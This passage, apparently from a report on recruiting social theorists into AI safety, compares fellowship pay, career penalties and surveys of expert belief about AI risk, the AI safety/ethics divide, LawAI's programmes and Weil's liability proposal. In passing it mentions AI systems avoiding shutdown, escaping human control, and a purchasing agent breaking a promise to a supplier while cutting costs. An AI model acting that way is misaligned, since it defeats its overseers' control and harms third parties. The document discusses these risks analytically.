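Theorists might also have more to give up. Programmes that recruit lawyers, economists and policy specialists pay considerably more than PIBBSS. PrincInt offered PIBBSS fellows $4,000 a month in London in the summer of 2026, and PIBBSS offered $3,000 a month in Cape Town the following winter. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, offered scholars of economics, law and related subjects $25,000 for less than three months through its 2026 *AI and Society Fellowship*. The IAPS policy fellowship paid $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows, over the same dates. LawAI's two-year fellowship for aspiring law professors pays $130,000 a year.

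| Fellowship | Length | Total cash | Cash per month | Main extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, Cape Town | About 3 months | $9,000 | $3,000 | Accommodation, workday meals, return flight |
| PIBBSS, London | 3 months | $12,000 | $4,000 | Housing support |
| IAPS | Under 3 months | $15,000 or $22,000 | $5,600 or $8,200 | Mentoring |
| Center for AI Safety | Under 3 months | $25,000 | $9,300 | Travel, lunch and dinner |
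| LawAI | 2 years | $260,000 | $10,800 | Benefits, research and travel budgets |

Housing narrows the pay gap between the short programmes. The Center for AI Safety normally expects fellows to pay for their own accommodation, so a fellow renting a San Francisco flat for $3,500 a month would have about $5,800 left. That is still nearly twice what a PIBBSS fellow in Cape Town receives on top of a free room.

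Whether these sums would raise or lower a scholar's income depends on her career stage. A doctoral student in any discipline may well earn less than $4,000 a month, so a summer at PIBBSS may be a pay rise. New assistant professors of economics at American research universities commonly earn well over $100,000 for nine months' work. Suppose one earns $135,000, or $15,000 a month, and could draw two more months' pay from her university or a grant over the summer. She would give up $30,000 to take $12,000 and housing support from PIBBSS, or $25,000 from the Center for AI Safety.

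She would also give up time. Many American universities decide on tenure after about six years, and professors do much of their research in the summer, when they aren't teaching. If a summer on AI safety produces nothing her department values, she has lost perhaps a sixth of her best research time. A postdoctoral neuroscientist risks a similar loss, though, because three months is an eighth of a two-year contract, during which she has to produce the papers she needs to get her next job.

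Lawyers have the most lucrative alternative. Large American law firms raised their starting salary to $225,000 in late 2023, while the US National Institutes of Health set its minimum stipend for new postdoctoral researchers at about $61,000 in 2024. Law firm pay may explain why few lawyers become theorists, but most legal theorists have already turned down that pay, so it cannot explain why they would choose a temporary post in a law faculty over one in AI safety.

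A better argument is that moving into AI safety gives social theorists less to fall back on if their academic careers fail. A physicist who learns machine learning over a summer improves her chances of a job at an AI company, whatever her department thinks of the project. A political theorist who spends the same summer studying the legitimacy of AI systems may face a similar penalty within her discipline, but her job prospects outside it improve much less because, judging by the 80,000 Hours job board, few employers advertise for that expertise.

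If so, career concerns deter theorists mainly because the field has so few jobs for them, and improving their job prospects would help recruitment more than raising the stipend. LawAI's fellowship improves those prospects by letting fellows spend most of two years writing articles for law journals, which count towards a career they already want.

### Have journals changed the cost?

AI is now fashionable, and theorists may no longer have to leave their disciplines to study it. The clearest example is philosophy, where the Center for AI Safety reports that its 2023 fellowship led to more than 25 papers and a special issue of a leading journal. In law, Boeglin and Weil have written about AI safety as legal scholars, and LawAI is betting that law schools will hire people because of such articles. LawAI also promises that its funders cannot influence fellows' research, partly because it expects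 hiring committees to want that assurance, so its staff apparently think the source of the money could still count against a candidate.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) gives a reason to expect the penalty for changing field to shrink further. It examines what happened to scientists during the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Those who stuck closely to their earlier topics kept publishing, but their work tended to have less impact than that of scientists who moved further. Most still changed direction only moderately. Deep learning had reorganised these scientists' field, however, and political theorists would benefit similarly from moving only if their own journals and departments came to value work on AI.

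More interest in AI does not necessarily mean more interest in AI safety. An economist can write about AI and wages, and a lawyer about AI and copyright, without considering whether an advanced system might escape human control. These topics may be less risky for a career because editors already know how to judge them. They could draw theorists to AI without reducing the shortage of theorists in alignment.

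Deadlines still cause friction. The Center for AI Safety is especially interested in projects that can produce a draft article, course or lecture series within three to six months. That timeline suits a field in which AI systems change every few months, but a junior political theorist would still have to justify to her department spending the summer on a lecture series.

Fini and his colleagues found that in Italy the penalty for working across disciplines was more than 50 percent larger for candidates with strong records than for those with weak ones, so a scholar who waits until she has made her name may face a larger penalty. They think panels see a successful outsider as a threat to the discipline because she could change its direction. A full professor no longer faces such a panel, so she can spend a year on AI safety without this risk, provided she believes the danger is real and trusts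 the people who warn of it.

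## Doubts about AI risk and distrust between research communities

A theorist with tenure, a suitable question and an invitation to work on AI safety may still decline because she does not believe that AI will transform society or endanger it. Or she may agree that AI is dangerous but distrust AI safety researchers because of their funders, their methods or the harms they prioritize. New evidence about what AI can do might persuade theorists who doubt the risk, but it would probably not win over those who object to the funders.

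### What economists expect from AI

Economists have recorded their doubts most precisely, because they publish forecasts. The best-known sceptical forecast came from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on how institutions affect prosperity. He is an institutional economist, like some of the people PIBBSS had trouble attracting. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He reached this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI would affect, about 4.6 percent, by the average saving on each, about 14.4 percent. An economist who accepted that estimate had little reason to spend a summer preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes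 society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Acemoglu's calculation covers savings on work that people already do, so the result would be too low if AI also made major discoveries or created new industries. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that many other academic economists had forecast immense effects.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published growth forecasts, which range from marginal to explosive. It attributes most of the difference to expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. AI researchers tend to expect it, and most economists don't.

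However, researchers found much less disagreement when they asked both groups the same questions. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with excellent records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for several scenarios for AI in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can run laboratories semi-autonomously and complete coding tasks that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

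| Group | Respondents | Average probability of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 62% |
| Highly accurate forecasters | 38 | 55% |
| General public | 401 | 59% |

Economists gave the rapid version alone a 14 percent chance. They were no more sceptical about growth than the other groups. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2 percent.

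Economists doubted that very capable machines would quickly make the economy grow much faster. Even if AI progress was rapid, their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent, about the US rate in the 1990s. In comments that the Forecasting Research Institute summarised, they noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants are slow to build, and that populations are ageing. They were also very uncertain, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in the rapid case. They did expect some large changes in that case, such as the richest tenth of Americans owning 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

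Growth forecasts are a poor guide to whether someone fears a catastrophe. An economist can expect slow growth and still worry that people will lose control of AI systems, and some respondents gave existential risk, war or social collapse as reasons why growth might be lower than expected. The survey also drew on famous economists and those who study AI or technological change. A specialist in the history of property rights may have thought about AI much less.

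### What lawyers, political scientists and sociologists say

The main survey of legal academics was more about future people than AI. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter ran it for the Legal Priorities Project, which became LawAI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Winter said the organisation focused on protecting future generations and on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority.

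Martínez and Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities around the English-speaking world, and report the results on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects groups including people alive today, future generations, animals, the environment and AI, and how much it should. They wanted the law to do more for future generations, and thought it could feasibly and predictably protect the long-term future. These views held across the main demographic groups. Martínez and Winter also asked who should have standing, the right to bring a case. The Environmental Law Institute notes that several of their questions involved climate change and environmental law.

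These results suggest that lawyers do not generally see the distant future as outside the law's concern, which removes one possible obstacle. They are little evidence of what lawyers think about AI risk, because someone can want to protect people in 2200 from rising seas without worrying about AI. Academics who care about future generations may also have been more willing to complete the questionnaire, and the survey took place before ChatGPT existed.

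Surveys of political scientists have mostly been about teaching. *Teaching and Learning Political Science in the Era of AI* (2026) draws on faculty surveys in which most instructors were sceptical of AI tools but thought students had to learn to engage with them. It is a draft chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026), a report by close to 60 scholars for the American Political Science Association. The report's overview describes attitudes to AI as ranging "from utopian to dystopian" and adds that many people think the technology is overhyped, at least in the short term, but it doesn't give the proportions.

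The evidence on sociologists is better, though it also comes from questions about AI as a tool. Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Sociological Research*, surveyed 433 people who had published in 50 sociology journals. The researchers oversampled authors who use computational methods and weighted the results to correct for this. About 24 percent of the computational authors and 11 percent of the others replied. Respondents' greatest concerns included AI's social and environmental effects, the quality of information, and large technology companies' control over these systems. Only 40 percent agreed that generative AI would keep improving over the next two or three years.

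Computational authors, probably the closest to analytical sociologists, held much the same views as the rest. Alvero and colleagues did not ask about catastrophic risk. Their respondents worried about corporate power, which suggests that they distrust the AI industry, but not necessarily the researchers who warn about its products.

Scepticism about AI catastrophe is also common among computer scientists, who join AI safety in large numbers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam of University College London reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that most were not especially worried about that threat. A field can evidently recruit from a discipline whose members mostly doubt its premise, as long as enough of them accept it.

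### The sociotechnical criticism

The other half of the explanation concerns scholars who accept that AI can do serious harm. Two social scientists, Sloane and Moss, objected to Irving and Askell's call for social scientists within the year. Their paper, *AI's social sciences deficit* (2019), cited that call and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, along with books on racial discrimination in technology and on listening as a research method.

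Sloane and Moss observed that technologists were increasingly asking social scientists to help make AI ethical, safe or aligned with human values. They thought it misguided to frame social issues only quantitatively, as things to study in abstract laboratory situations or thought experiments. They wanted engineers to draw on all the social sciences, including qualitative ones.

An experiment could miss the effect of workplace incentives. Suppose a benefits office buys a system that advises caseworkers on claims. Researchers could test how often caseworkers spot a bad recommendation, and find that they do so nine times out of ten. But someone who spent a month in the office might discover that nobody questions the advice because the manager ranks staff by how many cases they close.

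This objection could keep an ethnographer away from a programme built around experiments. It applies less well to the theorists PIBBSS wanted, many of whom use formal models or thought experiments. Sloane and Moss might have been nearly as dissatisfied with a fellowship of such theorists.

Four years later, Seth Lazar, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office, made a broader case in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They judged the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, which Lazar summarises as studying the risks of a technical system as part of the wider social systems around it. At the time, AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems,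 and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI.

In the case of the food wholesaler whose purchasing agent broke a promise to a box maker, a technical researcher would ask how the agent interpreted its instruction to cut costs. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask why nobody at the firm knew about the promise after the old manager retired, and whether the box maker had any way to complain. Data & Society, a research institute, adds that safety engineers in other fields have long worked this way.

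Lazar and Nelson acknowledged current and potential dangers from advanced AI, but objected to a narrow group deciding what counted as safety, a standard complaint in political theory. A scholar who distrusts a field's agenda can still join the field to change it, and Lazar did not stay away. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that he co-organised a two-day meeting in November 2023 between AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI.

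### How the field looks from outside

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study AI safety researchers as sociologists of science might study physicists. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge reinforce each other.

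They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers other members post, and eventually realises how much one community has shaped her career and how much it now influences companies and governments.

Money helped the community grow. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year. Theorists who already suspected that rich donors were setting the agenda would have found plenty of support for that view in this episode. Ahmed has also criticised the field's sense of urgency. According to the notes for the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency*, she thinks that the community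 keeps reproducing its own alarm, and that much of this alarm comes from American hostility to China.

Ahmed and colleagues aimed to describe a culture and did not ask outsiders why they had stayed away. Their account suggests that people who join by this route tend to share the community's moral outlook before they start work, which would filter out some social theorists without anyone rejecting them. But lawyers have followed similar routes, including the founders of the Legal Priorities Project, who took longtermist ideas into legal scholarship.

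A LessWrong post of the paper's abstract and introduction drew three comments, none of which discussed the argument. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't see its main point. Some people who report on AI safety have been more receptive to criticism like the paper's. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

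### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

A social theorist worried about AI can join the field of AI ethics instead of AI safety. AI ethics researchers concentrate on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions that people can't appeal. The field grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. A sociologist will probably recognise its questions and can work on them without having an opinion on human extinction.

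AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate little. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examines 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. About 83 percent of co-authorship links joined people in the same category, significantly more than when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose to about 91 percent.

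The boundary is less sharp than these figures suggest. Just over half of the authors had written work that matched both sets of keywords, although fewer than a tenth of the papers matched both. Because the data come from computer science conferences, they leave out most of what legal and political theorists publish.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers can have little contact without being hostile to each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. A language model gave each available text two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it addressed the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used these scores to sort 3,536 papers into four groups.

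| Relationship to the other field | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Largely ignores it | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Places both fields' concerns side by side without examining how they conflict | 72 | 2.0% |
| Examines disagreements and looks for shared problems | 59 | 1.7% |
| Rejects the other field's approach | 32 | 0.9% |

Three quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety, and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. Only 32 papers openly rejected the other field, and about 26 of them were ethics papers. Some of these ethics papers argued that fears of future extinction hide harms that AI already causes.

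The exact counts are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure may overstate the model's accuracy. A few misclassified papers could noticeably change the size of the small groups, but would not change the finding that most papers in each field ignore the other.

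The papers that engaged with the other field were often about values. Roughly three in ten of those that looked for shared problems dealt with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the papers that ignored the other field. Hostile authors questioned whether anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target for an AI system. Political theorists have long worked on that problem, so it is one of the subjects where they could contribute most, even though it divides the two fields more than any other.

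### How safety researchers have replied

Critics from AI ethics often argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Some safety researchers answer with a scoping argument, that demands for justice or inclusion are too general for an engineer to build into a model. This reply is less convincing to lawyers, who apply vague standards to particular cases every day.

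Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of the argument that attention to catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms. In three large online experiments, they showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms, which respondents generally worried about more than catastrophe. This is good evidence about the public's attention, but it does not settle the dispute about money, because a foundation with a fixed budget may still have to choose between funding work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms.

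Other researchers have tried to broaden the field. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and misinformation. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict over priorities but finds considerable overlap in what the different groups want, and proposes joint projects. A wider definition might make sceptical sociologists feel more welcome. It would also make the recruitment gap look smaller by counting people who already work in AI ethics.

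### Refusal or ignorance

Disbelief or distrust can be the main reason for the gap only if theorists know about AI safety research and decline to join it. Sloane and Moss clearly knew the work they criticised, as did Lazar, Nelson and Ahmed. But published critics are a biased sample, because scholars who have never come across alignment do not write articles against it.

The broader evidence is more consistent with theorists not knowing about AI safety than with their rejecting it. Most AI ethics papers do not mention safety, even though their authors study AI and publish at computer science conferences. A contract theorist or legal philosopher has much less reason to encounter the field. PIBBSS's organisers also reported no refusals from theorists.

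Doubt about AI risk may also be connected to unfamiliarity with the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have looked for them. If the first explanation is right, some apparent disbelief would fade as people learned the arguments.

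Disbelief would also have to be much more common among theorists than among philosophers. A philosopher was perhaps five times as likely as an economist to join PIBBSS's first cohort. If only people who believed in the risk joined, and believers in both disciplines were equally likely to do so, believers would have to be five times as common among philosophers. That might mean 75 percent of philosophers and 15 percent of economists, which seems implausible.

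But a fellowship recruits people with unusually strong convictions, and a smaller difference in average belief can produce the same ratio. Suppose belief follows a bell curve of the same width in both disciplines, and only people at least two standard deviations above the economists' average would give up a summer. About 2.3 percent of economists would qualify. If the philosophers' average were 0.8 standard deviations higher, about 11.5 percent would qualify, five times the share of economists, even though most economists and philosophers held similar views. None of these surveys compares philosophers with economists, so disbelief remains a possible cause.

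Distrust is harder to test, because a scholar who dislikes the field's donors can simply ignore an advertisement. Researchers could show theorists two otherwise identical invitations, one from a university and one from an organisation funded by effective altruists, and see which drew more replies. If both drew equally few, the source of the money would probably not be the problem.

### Has opinion shifted in 2026?

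Doubt has eased among prominent economists, at least about whether AI could transform the economy. On 13 July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates and many other economists and AI researchers released a joint statement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), with more than 200 signatures. They said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could cause an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They also urged economists to study the economics of transformative AI. Acemoglu signed the statement two years after publishing his low estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption, though he had also called much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless".

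The signatories were self-selected, so they do not represent all economists. Two of the four organisers also had ties to AI organisations. Anton Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham worked at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. A press article quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026) suggests a more cautious shift. It reported that most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but had begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon could.

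Political scientists and sociologists are also paying more attention to AI. The American Political Science Association set up its task force in autumn 2025. In *Field Theory* (2026), Nelson argues that AI requires social scientists to return to theories of how technology and social order shape each other. Neither development shows whether more scholars fear a catastrophe.

The surveys of economists, lawyers and sociologists all ended before the widely reported AI safety incidents of summer 2026, so they cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. The economists' statement gives large-scale job losses as its example of a risk and does not mention AI systems escaping human control. Acemoglu said he signed it because AI urgently needed to be redirected to benefit workers and society.

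## Outreach to legal scholars

Law was one of the disciplines PIBBSS struggled to reach in 2022, but the Legal Priorities Project was already recruiting legal scholars. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the project began at Harvard Law School in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez set out to identify the legal research that would do the most good. They wanted lawyers to work on protecting future generations and reducing existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. These risks included AI, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change. If legal scholars as a group had rejected this way of thinking, hardly any would have applied.

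### A call addressed to lawyers

The Legal Priorities Project's first programme, the Summer Research Fellowship, paid doctoral students, postdocs and advanced law students to do research for eight to ten weeks under someone more senior. In 2020 and 2021, applicants could suggest their own topics. In September 2022 the project added the Summer Institute, a week of talks, debates and workshops in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. The table compares the project's published application numbers for each round with those for PIBBSS's first fellowship.

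| Programme | Length | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Research Fellowship, 2020 | 8–10 weeks | 72 | 6 | 12 |
| Summer Research Fellowship, 2021 | 8–10 weeks | 148 | 15 | 10 |
| Summer Institute, 2022 | 1 week | 473 | 35 | 14 |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 12 weeks, after a 6-week reading group | 121 | 20 | 6 |

In 2022, a call to lawyers drew almost four times as many applications as a call to ten disciplines. But the Institute required only a week in Oxford, which a student could attend without giving up a summer job, while PIBBSS wanted people who could carry out a research project over several months. About three quarters of the Institute's applicants were undergraduates or master's students, and only 65 were working towards doctorates. A fifth of all applicants came from the University of Oxford, presumably in part because they lived nearby. The Institute's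 subject was also broad enough to attract people who wanted to sue governments over climate change, who had no reason to apply to PIBBSS.

The 2021 fellowship is a fairer comparison, since it was also a summer-long research programme. It drew 148 applications, only slightly more than PIBBSS received a year later, but nearly all presumably came from a single discipline. The subjects still differ, because fellows that year could work on climate law or pandemics.

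That difference disappeared in 2023, when the project restricted its fellowship to AI. In a comment under *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), Legal Priorities Project staff reported 864 applications for 8 to 12 weeks of research on how law could reduce existential risks from AI. A reader complained that the fellowship had been announced after most American law students had made their summer plans. The staff knew this, but their funder would pay only if they found suitable applicants, so they went ahead. Even so, 122 applications came from the United States. ChatGPT had been released since the first PIBBSS call, and its release must account for some of the interest.

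These figures suggest that a call written for lawyers reaches many people whom a general call misses. It also reaches more people outside effective altruism. Of the Institute's 473 applicants, 402 had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, whereas 14 of PIBBSS's first 20 fellows had already come across AI risk.

Only 14 of these 402 newcomers (3.5 percent) attended the Institute, compared with 21 of the other 71 applicants (30 percent). Applicants who already knew about longtermism were thus more than eight times as likely to take part. They may have written better applications or shown a stronger commitment. A list of participants would therefore give a poor idea of how widely the call had spread.

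The figures are much less informative about legal theorists, because the Legal Priorities Project sorted its applicants by degree and law school ranking, not by what they studied. If one in twenty of the Institute's 65 doctoral applicants worked on legal theory, that would be about three people, which PIBBSS's organisers might also have called a weak response.

### Professors who applied

Established academics also responded. In June 2022 the project held a conference on longtermism and law with Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg, who had been a fellow at the project the year before. According to the Legal Priorities Project, 67 researchers applied and 29 got in. Twenty-five of the applicants were professors at some level, including an emeritus professor and several lecturers in the British sense.

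Earlier that year the project had advertised several senior research posts and received 79 applications, nearly half of them from full, associate or assistant professors or their equivalents abroad. It made one offer, to Matthijs Maas, another former fellow. The project considered many applicants highly qualified but too new to its priorities, and said its main bottleneck was the lack of senior researchers who already knew about existential risk. Some of the applicants were probably just looking for a job. However, a professor who wants to work on this subject but has not yet learned it is an ideal candidate for a training programme, and the project's longer programme was for students and postdocs.

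Its writing competition made fewer demands on senior scholars. The project offered prizes of $2,500 to $30,000 for papers on how governments' cost-benefit analyses should account for catastrophic and existential risks. A specialist in regulation could enter a paper close to her existing work and then return to her usual subject. Law professors from Harvard and the University of Illinois helped judge the anonymous entries. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former summer fellow, won first prize, and two established law professors, Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, won second prizes. The organisers later worried that poor timing had reduced the competition's impact.

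The project kept in touch with people between programmes through an online network, which had about 300 members by the end of 2022, and a newsletter with about 1,000 subscribers. It also held dinners for 15 to 40 people at effective altruism conferences, but most guests were already there for the conference, so the dinners can't have brought in many newcomers. Small grants for student reading groups at ITAM, a university in Mexico City where Winter taught, probably brought in more. At least two of the groups' organisers had not known about longtermism beforehand and went on to paid work connected with effective altruism.

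### What became of the participants

The project's reports name about a dozen people who moved into related work. Most went into policy research or began recruiting others. Jonas Schuett and Leonie Koessler went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Renan Araújo became a research manager at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. Cecil Abungu started a fellowship in Nairobi. José Villalobos, who had studied whether lawsuits could reduce existential risk, joined the project's staff.

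Colin Bradley, a 2021 fellow, came closer to legal theory. Two of his fellowship projects became articles in the *Yale Law Journal* and the *Stanford Law Review*, one on solidarity and legitimacy, the other on whether electoral districts must contain equal numbers of people or only of voters. Law schools would consider this an outstanding result for a summer, but neither article was about AI, so they added nothing to AI research.

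These are success stories that the project chose to publish. Four months after the Institute, staff asked participants what positive outcomes they could trace back to it, so the answers were likely to be favorable. One participant had turned down a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work, and another had started a working group on law and AI. After the Hamburg conference, a doctoral researcher with a nearly finished thesis reported adding some of the ideas to its introduction, chapters and footnotes. That may be fairly typical for a scholar already committed to a subject. The project admitted that it had too few staff to follow participants closely, so it could not say how many changed direction.

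### From future generations to AI

In 2023 the project decided to concentrate on AI. Its staff now expected transformative AI sooner, and they had found legal academics and policymakers more willing to take AI seriously since the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers were also beginning to agree on practical measures that lawyers could contribute to, such as safety evaluations. Another reason was that the collapse of FTX, whose founder had funded many longtermist projects, had made academics and officials wary of work labelled longtermist. Finally, the staff thought they had already made much of the case for legal protection of future generations, which their survey of legal academics supported, and that more research on it would achieve less.

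The new name, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), dropped any reference to longtermism, the philosophy that had inspired the project. A legal scholar who disliked longtermism could now work with LawAI on AI liability without taking a position on what we owe people in the distant future. This may have removed one source of distrust, though philanthropists still funded the institute.

The change also moved the organisation further from legal theory. It planned to spend more time on American law and on reports that officials could use quickly, and less on what it called theoretical academic research. Fellows would choose from a list of topics or settle on one with a supervisor. In the call for 2024, LawAI suggested studying how liability would apply to harm from AI, which powers American agencies already had, and how the constitutional right to free speech would affect regulation. These are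 mostly questions about what the law requires in a particular jurisdiction. They suited a scholar of administrative law better than someone who studies what makes a rule binding, who would have had to propose her own topic.

The 2024 round, which closed in February and so avoided the timing problem, drew 638 applications, fewer than the year before. The total for 2025 was 6,089, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That year LawAI also started three events, with more than 200 participants in total, and its staff grew from 20 to 28.

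The jump should be read with some caution, because the total doesn't separate students, practising lawyers and academics, all of whom can apply. It also counts applications rather than people, and LawAI now asks for a separate application to each of its three tracks (American law, European law and Legal Frontiers), so one person could be counted three times. Even a third of 6,089 would be more than three times the 2024 figure, though. By 2025 LawAI had no trouble attracting applicants with legal training.

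The Legal Frontiers track is the most likely to suit a theorist. Its team works on law-following AI (systems that refuse to break the law) and on how the rule of law could survive when governments automate their decisions. For the summer of 2027, LawAI invites applicants who use legal history, law and economics, or originalism (the view that a constitution keeps the meaning it had at adoption). It has previously taken law professors as well as students. Candidates from outside law may apply if they can explain how their research would help shape law and policy for advanced AI.

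### An alternative to a visiting professorship

In 2026 LawAI began recruiting for a longer programme, its two-year Law & AI Academic Fellowship for aspiring American law professors. It is meant to replace the temporary law school post, often called a visiting assistant professorship, that they would otherwise take. Its terms correspond closely to the obstacles that seem to keep scholars out of AI safety.

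| What LawAI offers | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|
| A two-year post as an alternative to a visiting assistant professorship | Work in AI safety rarely leads back to a university career |
| Law journal articles as the main output | Hiring committees give little credit for forum posts and policy reports |
| A mentor from legal academia, and practice interviews | Most AI safety mentors cannot judge legal scholarship |
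| No compulsory teaching | Newcomers need time to learn a second subject |
| Freedom to choose questions, publish without approval and criticise LawAI or its funders | Scholars may distrust the field's donors |
| A possible start as late as September 2027, and a possible third year | Law schools hire on a fixed annual calendar |

LawAI's guarantees of academic freedom are unusually specific. Fellows can refuse any contact with its consulting for governments and companies, and its confidentiality agreement exempts their scholarly work. Funders have no say in hiring, except that some of LawAI's own employees have donated to it and may influence whom it chooses, which LawAI discloses.

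None of this addresses scholars' doubts that AI will be transformative. LawAI expects that it will be, and considers whether a candidate's research interests suit changes on that scale. A scholar who expects AI to matter about as much as earlier office technology has little chance of being selected.

Legal theorists might also hesitate, because LawAI's advertisement asks for people who are "not content with research that is merely theoretical or interesting". Legal philosophy is still one of eight approaches that LawAI says it would support, and its list of topics includes legal alignment and the written "constitutions" that companies give their models. A philosopher of law could argue that a good theory of interpretation would help anyone who has to write rules for an AI system, but she might equally conclude that LawAI wants somebody else.

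Applications closed on 31 July 2026, and the results are not yet known. A fellow who starts in September 2027 would finish in 2029, so it may take several years to learn whether law schools hire the programme's fellows. Because LawAI is selecting people who already have a good chance of being hired, it would also need to compare them with similar candidates who took ordinary visiting posts to tell whether the programme helped.

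### Gabriel Weil's liability scheme

Gabriel Weil, the best-known legal recruit to PIBBSS, was already an assistant professor of law when he joined its 2023 fellowship, which had no particular focus on law. The organisers, Nora and Dusan, listed his move into AI alignment among the highlights of the year. The first topic in the Legal Priorities Project's call that summer, liability for abnormally dangerous activities, was close to his subject, but the call was for students, doctoral candidates and postdocs.

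Weil's paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is about making AI companies bear the cost of the risks they create. Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them, even without a contract between them. Usually they must show that the defendant was careless, which is difficult when nobody fully understands the system that failed. Weil proposes strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. The company then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, including those no court would have thought to require.

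Strict liability alone would not be enough for catastrophes. A company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns, no insurer could cover it, and after the worst disasters there might be no court left to hear the case. Weil proposes that courts charge companies for uninsurable risks through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases an AI agent with a dangerous flaw. Of every 1,000 accidents the flaw causes, 999 do $10 million of damage each and one does $1 trillion. The average harm is then about $1.01 billion per accident. Under strict liability the company would expect to pay only about $110 million per accident, because in the worst case it would lose $100 billion and go bankrupt. Adding about $900 million in punitive damages to each smaller accident would close the gap, and the company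 could afford to pay. It would then have a strong reason to fix the flaw, preferably before any accident but at least after the first.

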